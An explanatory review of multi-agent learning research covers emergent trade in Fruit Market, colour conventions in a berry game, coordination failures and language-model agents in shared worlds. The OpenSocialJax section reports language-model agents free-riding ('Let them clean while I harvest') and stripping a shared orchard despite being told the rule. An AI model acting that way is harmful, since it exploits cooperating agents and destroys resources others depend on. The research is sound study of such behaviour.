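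The agents learned to trade early in training. Apple Farmers learned to produce mostly apples and eat almost only bananas. When both kinds of tree were equally common, the usual trade began at one apple for one banana, moved to two for two, then to three apples for two bananas, and settled at three for three. When apple trees were twice as common, it settled at three apples for two bananas. More generally, apples became cheaper when apple trees were plentiful and more expensive when they were scarce. Both sides gained at every price on offer, so the rules did not force this result. On maps where the two fruits grew in different regions, prices differed from place to place, and some agents learned to support themselves by carrying fruit between regions.

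The agents' behavior matched economics textbooks only partly. When the researchers multiplied the Banana Farmers' reward for apples by five, neither the price nor the production of apples changed, although the farmers could have gained by outbidding one another.

### What stopped trade

Johanson and colleagues then changed the world in small ways to find out what trade depended on.

| Change | Result |
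|---|---|
| Hunger costs nothing | Almost no trade |
| Hunger costs nothing, but farmers cannot pick the fruit they prefer | Trade appears, but later |
| Players can drop fruit or hand it over, but not make offers | Agents soon stop using these actions |
| Offers must match exactly | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 runs |
| Players build each offer one fruit at a time | Trade in only 4 of 14 runs |
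| Each step of movement costs 1 instead of 0.25 | Trade largely disappears |
| An older learning method (A2C) replaces the usual one | No trade, and half the agents never do better than standing still |

Most surprisingly, agents do not learn to trade without a hunger penalty, even though trained agents almost never incur it. In the normal game, a player that has not eaten for 30 steps loses 1 point per step until it eats. An agent that has discovered eating tends to eat whatever it picks, and an offer from a player with no fruit has no effect. Agents trained with the penalty carry some spare fruit, so their random offers sometimes lead to a swap. Without the penalty, agents carried less than one fruit of each kind on average.

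They also spent most of their time on the trees that bore their favourite fruit, so they had little that anyone else wanted. When the researchers prevented this, trade did appear without the penalty, but only after about 30 million steps. Both habits therefore seem to have hindered trade. Each worked well enough for the agents but kept them from finding a better way to live.

### Why a joint discovery is harder than a solo one

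If two agents each try a seemingly worse action on 5% of steps, independently of each other, they try it together about once in 400 steps. When the action is rewarded only if both take it at the same moment, each agent mostly sees it fail and learns to try it less often.

Fruit Market's design removes much of this difficulty. An offer stays in force until the player trades, cancels it or replaces it, so players do not have to act at the same moment. Offers also don't have to match exactly. If two players each choose one of the eighteen offers at random, the chance that their offers are compatible is 2/9, compared with 1/18 for an exact match.

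Exact matching hardly delayed the start of trade when both fruits were equally common, but it did more harm afterwards by keeping the price at one apple for one banana. Under the normal rule, a seller who offers three apples for two bananas when everyone else offers two apples gets served first, and so benefits immediately from trying a new price. Under exact matching, a seller who changes the price has to wait until a buyer changes too.

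A further experiment separates the difficulty of trading from the difficulty of learning to trade together. When agents faced a movement penalty of 1 per step, trade among them largely disappeared. With the same penalty, they learned to trade consistently if the map had a marketplace that always stood in the same spot and made the same offer. Because the marketplace wasn't learning, each agent only had to discover trading on its own.

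The failure of dropping and giving is weaker evidence about exploration because these actions also change the players' incentives. Suppose an Apple Farmer with one apple meets a Banana Farmer with one banana. Each fruit is worth 1 to its owner and 8 to the other player. The table gives the Apple Farmer's reward first.

| | Banana Farmer gives | Banana Farmer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Apple Farmer gives** | 8, 8 | 0, 9 |
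| **Apple Farmer keeps** | 9, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trading by giving fruit is a prisoner's dilemma, so even players who know the rules have a reason not to give. When players make offers instead, the program swaps both fruits or neither, and a player whose offer nobody accepts loses nothing. Johanson's team accept that their trading mechanism stands in for the customs and institutions, such as property, that let people exchange goods without being robbed. They expect that groups of people would learn to trade by giving, but they did not test this.

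The usual remedy for poor exploration, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, helps less here. Each agent calculates the bonus from its own experience, so the bonus doesn't encourage two agents to try their parts of a joint action at the same time.

### Agreeing on a colour

Two agents are enough for trade, but Köster and colleagues studied a discovery that needs most of a population. In their game, 24 agents live among 685 berry plants of five colours. An agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can replant an unripe berry in another colour, or "zap" another player, which removes that player for 200 steps. The ripening rate rises steeply with the number of plants of the same colour. Everyone would eat far more if the whole map were one colour, but agents with different tastes would choose different colours.

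This is the problem of two friends who want to meet at a concert but prefer different composers, with more players. The friends know what their choices are, but the agents don't know at first that planting speeds up ripening or that a single colour is possible. The agents also need thousands of moves to carry out what the friends can do with one choice.

The researchers separated the difficulties by varying the starting map and the agents' tastes.

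| Colours at the start | Favourite colours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One | The same for everyone | The most berries |
| One | Four equal groups | Just as many berries, because agents learn to leave the colour alone |
| Five | The same for everyone | Fewer berries, because agents stop planting too soon |
| Five | Four equal groups | The fewest berries, and more zapping |

In the third case, all the agents want the same map but fail to produce it. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and all 24 agents share the benefit. Once the most common colour covered about 58% of the plants, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. This *free-rider problem* occurred in every population that had to do the planting itself.

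The fourth case adds a *start-up problem*. Early on, an agent that plants red may be wasting its time because the map may turn yellow. This risk is smaller for an agent with many allies. When the largest group was below a certain size, hardly anyone planted to support the leading colour. Above that size, contributions rose quickly to the level that gives 58%, though a large group did not always succeed.

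Some agents also came to follow conventions that went against their own preferences. In a long run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group first planted the colour it preferred. The agents who preferred blue then switched to planting red, the colour of the largest group, and the agents who preferred yellow followed. They did this without agreement or planning, since the networks only strengthen actions that have led to reward. Köster and colleagues take this as evidence that habit alone can produce some conventions, whereas classical game theory relies on common knowledge and reasoning to explain them.

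### Do other learners keep an agent exploring?

Learners who get in each other's way may also push each other towards discoveries. Johanson and colleagues call this "explore by exploitation". An agent that only ever does what currently earns the most reward must still change its behaviour when the others change theirs. In Fruit Market, for example, an agent had nothing to gain from becoming a merchant and carrying fruit across the map until other agents had learned to trade and prices in different places had drifted apart. After that, small steps in the right direction were already rewarded, so an agent needed no special urge to experiment.

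The effects of many agents learning together are clearest in competition. When one player finds a good attack, the others have a reason to find a defence, which makes a new attack worthwhile. In earlier research, agents playing hide-and-seek discovered tools and learned to use them strategically through this kind of competition.

However, the same pressure can stop exploration or send it in a bad direction. Johanson's team grant that a population could in theory explore for ever, but say that in practice it often reaches an equilibrium and stops, even if a large joint change would help every agent. In an earlier game about harvesting a shared orchard, agents that acted at random usually scored higher than agents that had begun to learn, because the learners first discovered how to strip the trees.

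Exploration can stop especially early when everyone has the same goal. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained four agents to go to four different squares on a small grid. All 24 ways to divide the squares are equally good, so the agents settle on one and have no reason to try the others. Agents trained by a standard method scored 990 with their training partners, but only 77 with partners from a separate run of the same training. They had learned one another's habits rather than how to divide the squares with any partner.

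The agents' adaptation to one another had removed the variety in their behaviour, so Kang and colleagues added it deliberately. They penalised some of the training partners for entering certain states, which forced those partners to find other ways of doing the task. Agents that trained with these partners scored 957 with new ones.

Learning quickly can also be a disadvantage. In one version of Fruit Market, players could either make offers or accept the best offer nearby. Accepting is easier to learn. In all fourteen runs, one kind of farmer ended up only accepting, and the price then moved in favour of the farmers who made the offers. When both fruits were equally common, the farmers who made offers earned almost 1,500 per episode and the others just over 1,000.

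### Language models in worlds with hidden rules

The agents in the 2020 and 2022 studies began with no knowledge. Researchers have since put language models into shared worlds, and these agents begin with a great deal of general knowledge and can read instructions. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models this way. Five agents share a world for five trials of at most 400 steps each. The world's hidden rules stay the same throughout, and each agent keeps notes between trials. The agents cannot talk to each other or see each other's scores.

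In one of the two games, OpenCleanup, apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough. To clean it, an agent picks up two tools, and the order matters. Four kinds of tool make sixteen ordered pairs, and seven of these have an effect. Five each remove light waste of one colour, and the other two turn darker waste into lighter waste. There are 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven effects to the sixteen pairs. An agent learns little from a failed test, because a pair that does nothing to green waste may be the one that removes red.

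Agents learned nearly all the tool pairs they would ever know in the first two trials, at most 800 steps, and almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. Fruit Market's agents needed tens of millions of steps to begin trading in some versions. The tasks differ, but the language models' prior knowledge and instructions clearly save them much blind trial and error. Agents even learn from the instructions that a working tool comes from two pick-ups in order, and must then find out which ones.

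Learning the rules did not make the agents cooperate. Guo and colleagues measured how widely each team shared the cleaning, on a scale from one (a single agent does it all) to five (everyone does the same amount). For nearly every model, the figure fell from trial to trial. One agent running on GPT-6 Sol removed no waste in two trials and ate 10 apples in the first and 15 in the second. It then listed in its notes what three of the others were cleaning and added, "Let them clean while I harvest." Four models cleaned less and earned less in later trials.

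In the second game, OpenHarvest, apples regrow only while other apples hang nearby. The agents are not told how much reward each colour of apple gives or how ripeness affects regrowth, but their instructions state that a patch eaten bare produces nothing more. Every team still stripped the orchard before the end of each trial. Ignorance of the rules cannot be the main reason, since the agents had been told the most important one.

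Claude Opus 5.5 waited for apples to regrow and so kept its orchard alive much longer than the other models did. Its agents were all copies of the same model, and from the third trial on, almost all of them concluded that waiting did not benefit them because the others took the apples anyway.

Guo's team also placed five different models together in one world. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. The models that cleaned least gained most, and Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Claude gave up restraint, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and the orchard died as early as it did with the weaker models. One agent can clean the river for the whole group, but it can't preserve apples that the other four are picking. Each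 model played only three hidden configurations of each game, so the small differences between models are less reliable than the pattern they share.

Discovering the rules is hard even for a strong model playing alone. In the puzzles of *Witness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 59.9 when it had to discover the rules and 97.8 when it was given them. A much smaller model gained only 2.1 points from being given the rules, because it also struggled to apply them.

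Agents that find different parts of the rules could in principle pool them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much knowledge survives when one agent passes it to the next. The test used 56 small worlds, each with rules that fit into 300 characters. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives in a world and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

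All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent after four, and 19% to 48% of what a model gained from its own history was lost in the notes. Agents who received the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents was harmless in itself. Learning suffered because some rules can be seen only over several lives. A writer who has seen one life and the previous note cannot state such a rule, and the observations that would have revealed it are gone. When each writer could consult the record of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was greatest.

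Liu's agents had no reason to mislead each other or leave the work to others, so these losses are in addition to those caused by conflicts of interest in OpenSocialJax.

### Harsanyi's definition without his solution

Köster's and Johanson's teams use "incomplete information" correctly by Harsanyi's definition, and more accurately than the many papers that apply it to poker. His definition covers games whose players don't know their own payoffs or what strategies the others have, and a Fruit Market agent knows neither. The term would not suit *TerraLingua* (2026), another simulated society of language models. Every agent there receives the same statement of the world's global rules but sees only its own surroundings, so it mainly lacks information about the current state.

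Harsanyi's solution assumes that players know their own type and the distribution from which chance drew everyone's types, and that they reason from this knowledge to an equilibrium. An outsider could describe Fruit Market in those terms, since the two kinds of farmer are types and the program draws five agents of each kind for every episode, much like Harsanyi's lottery over populations of possible players. But the agents don't know that there are two kinds, and they aren't told which kind they are, so they have to find out by eating.

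The agents also hold no prior, common or private. A network of this kind stores the probability of taking each action and the expected reward, but no probabilities for which rules are in force. Both teams deliberately reject the Bayesian approach for such cases because they consider it valid only in Savage's small worlds. Their agents face Harsanyi's problem but deal with it by adjusting to whatever happens.

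Köster and colleagues trained twelve networks to play a game without knowing its rules. Five of the networks preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. For each episode, 24 players were drawn from these networks at random, with repeats, so red lovers were in the majority in some episodes and not in others. This draw is like the chance move that opens a Harsanyi game. Players who understood it could have watched what the others planted, worked out which taste was most common in that episode, and planted that colour too. The networks did not learn to change convention from one episode to the next.

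OpenSocialJax comes closer to Harsanyi's form. Its formal description begins with a chance move that draws the hidden configuration from a distribution and keeps it fixed for all five trials. No agent learns anything about the draw in advance, so the configuration is a fact that nobody knows rather than a type. Harsanyi averaged out such facts, but that does not work over repeated trials. The instructions give agents the form of the rules but not the odds, and no agent can see what the others have been told, so the setting has no common prior either. Guo and colleagues list as an open problem how to train agents from scratch to adapt to such a hidden draw.

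Without a prior, equilibrium analysis is also less useful for predicting what the agents will do. In the berry game, a map of any single colour is an equilibrium, and when four equal groups each prefer a different colour, the payoffs favour none of those four over the others. When Köster and colleagues made one colour brighter on the screen, that colour took over the map.
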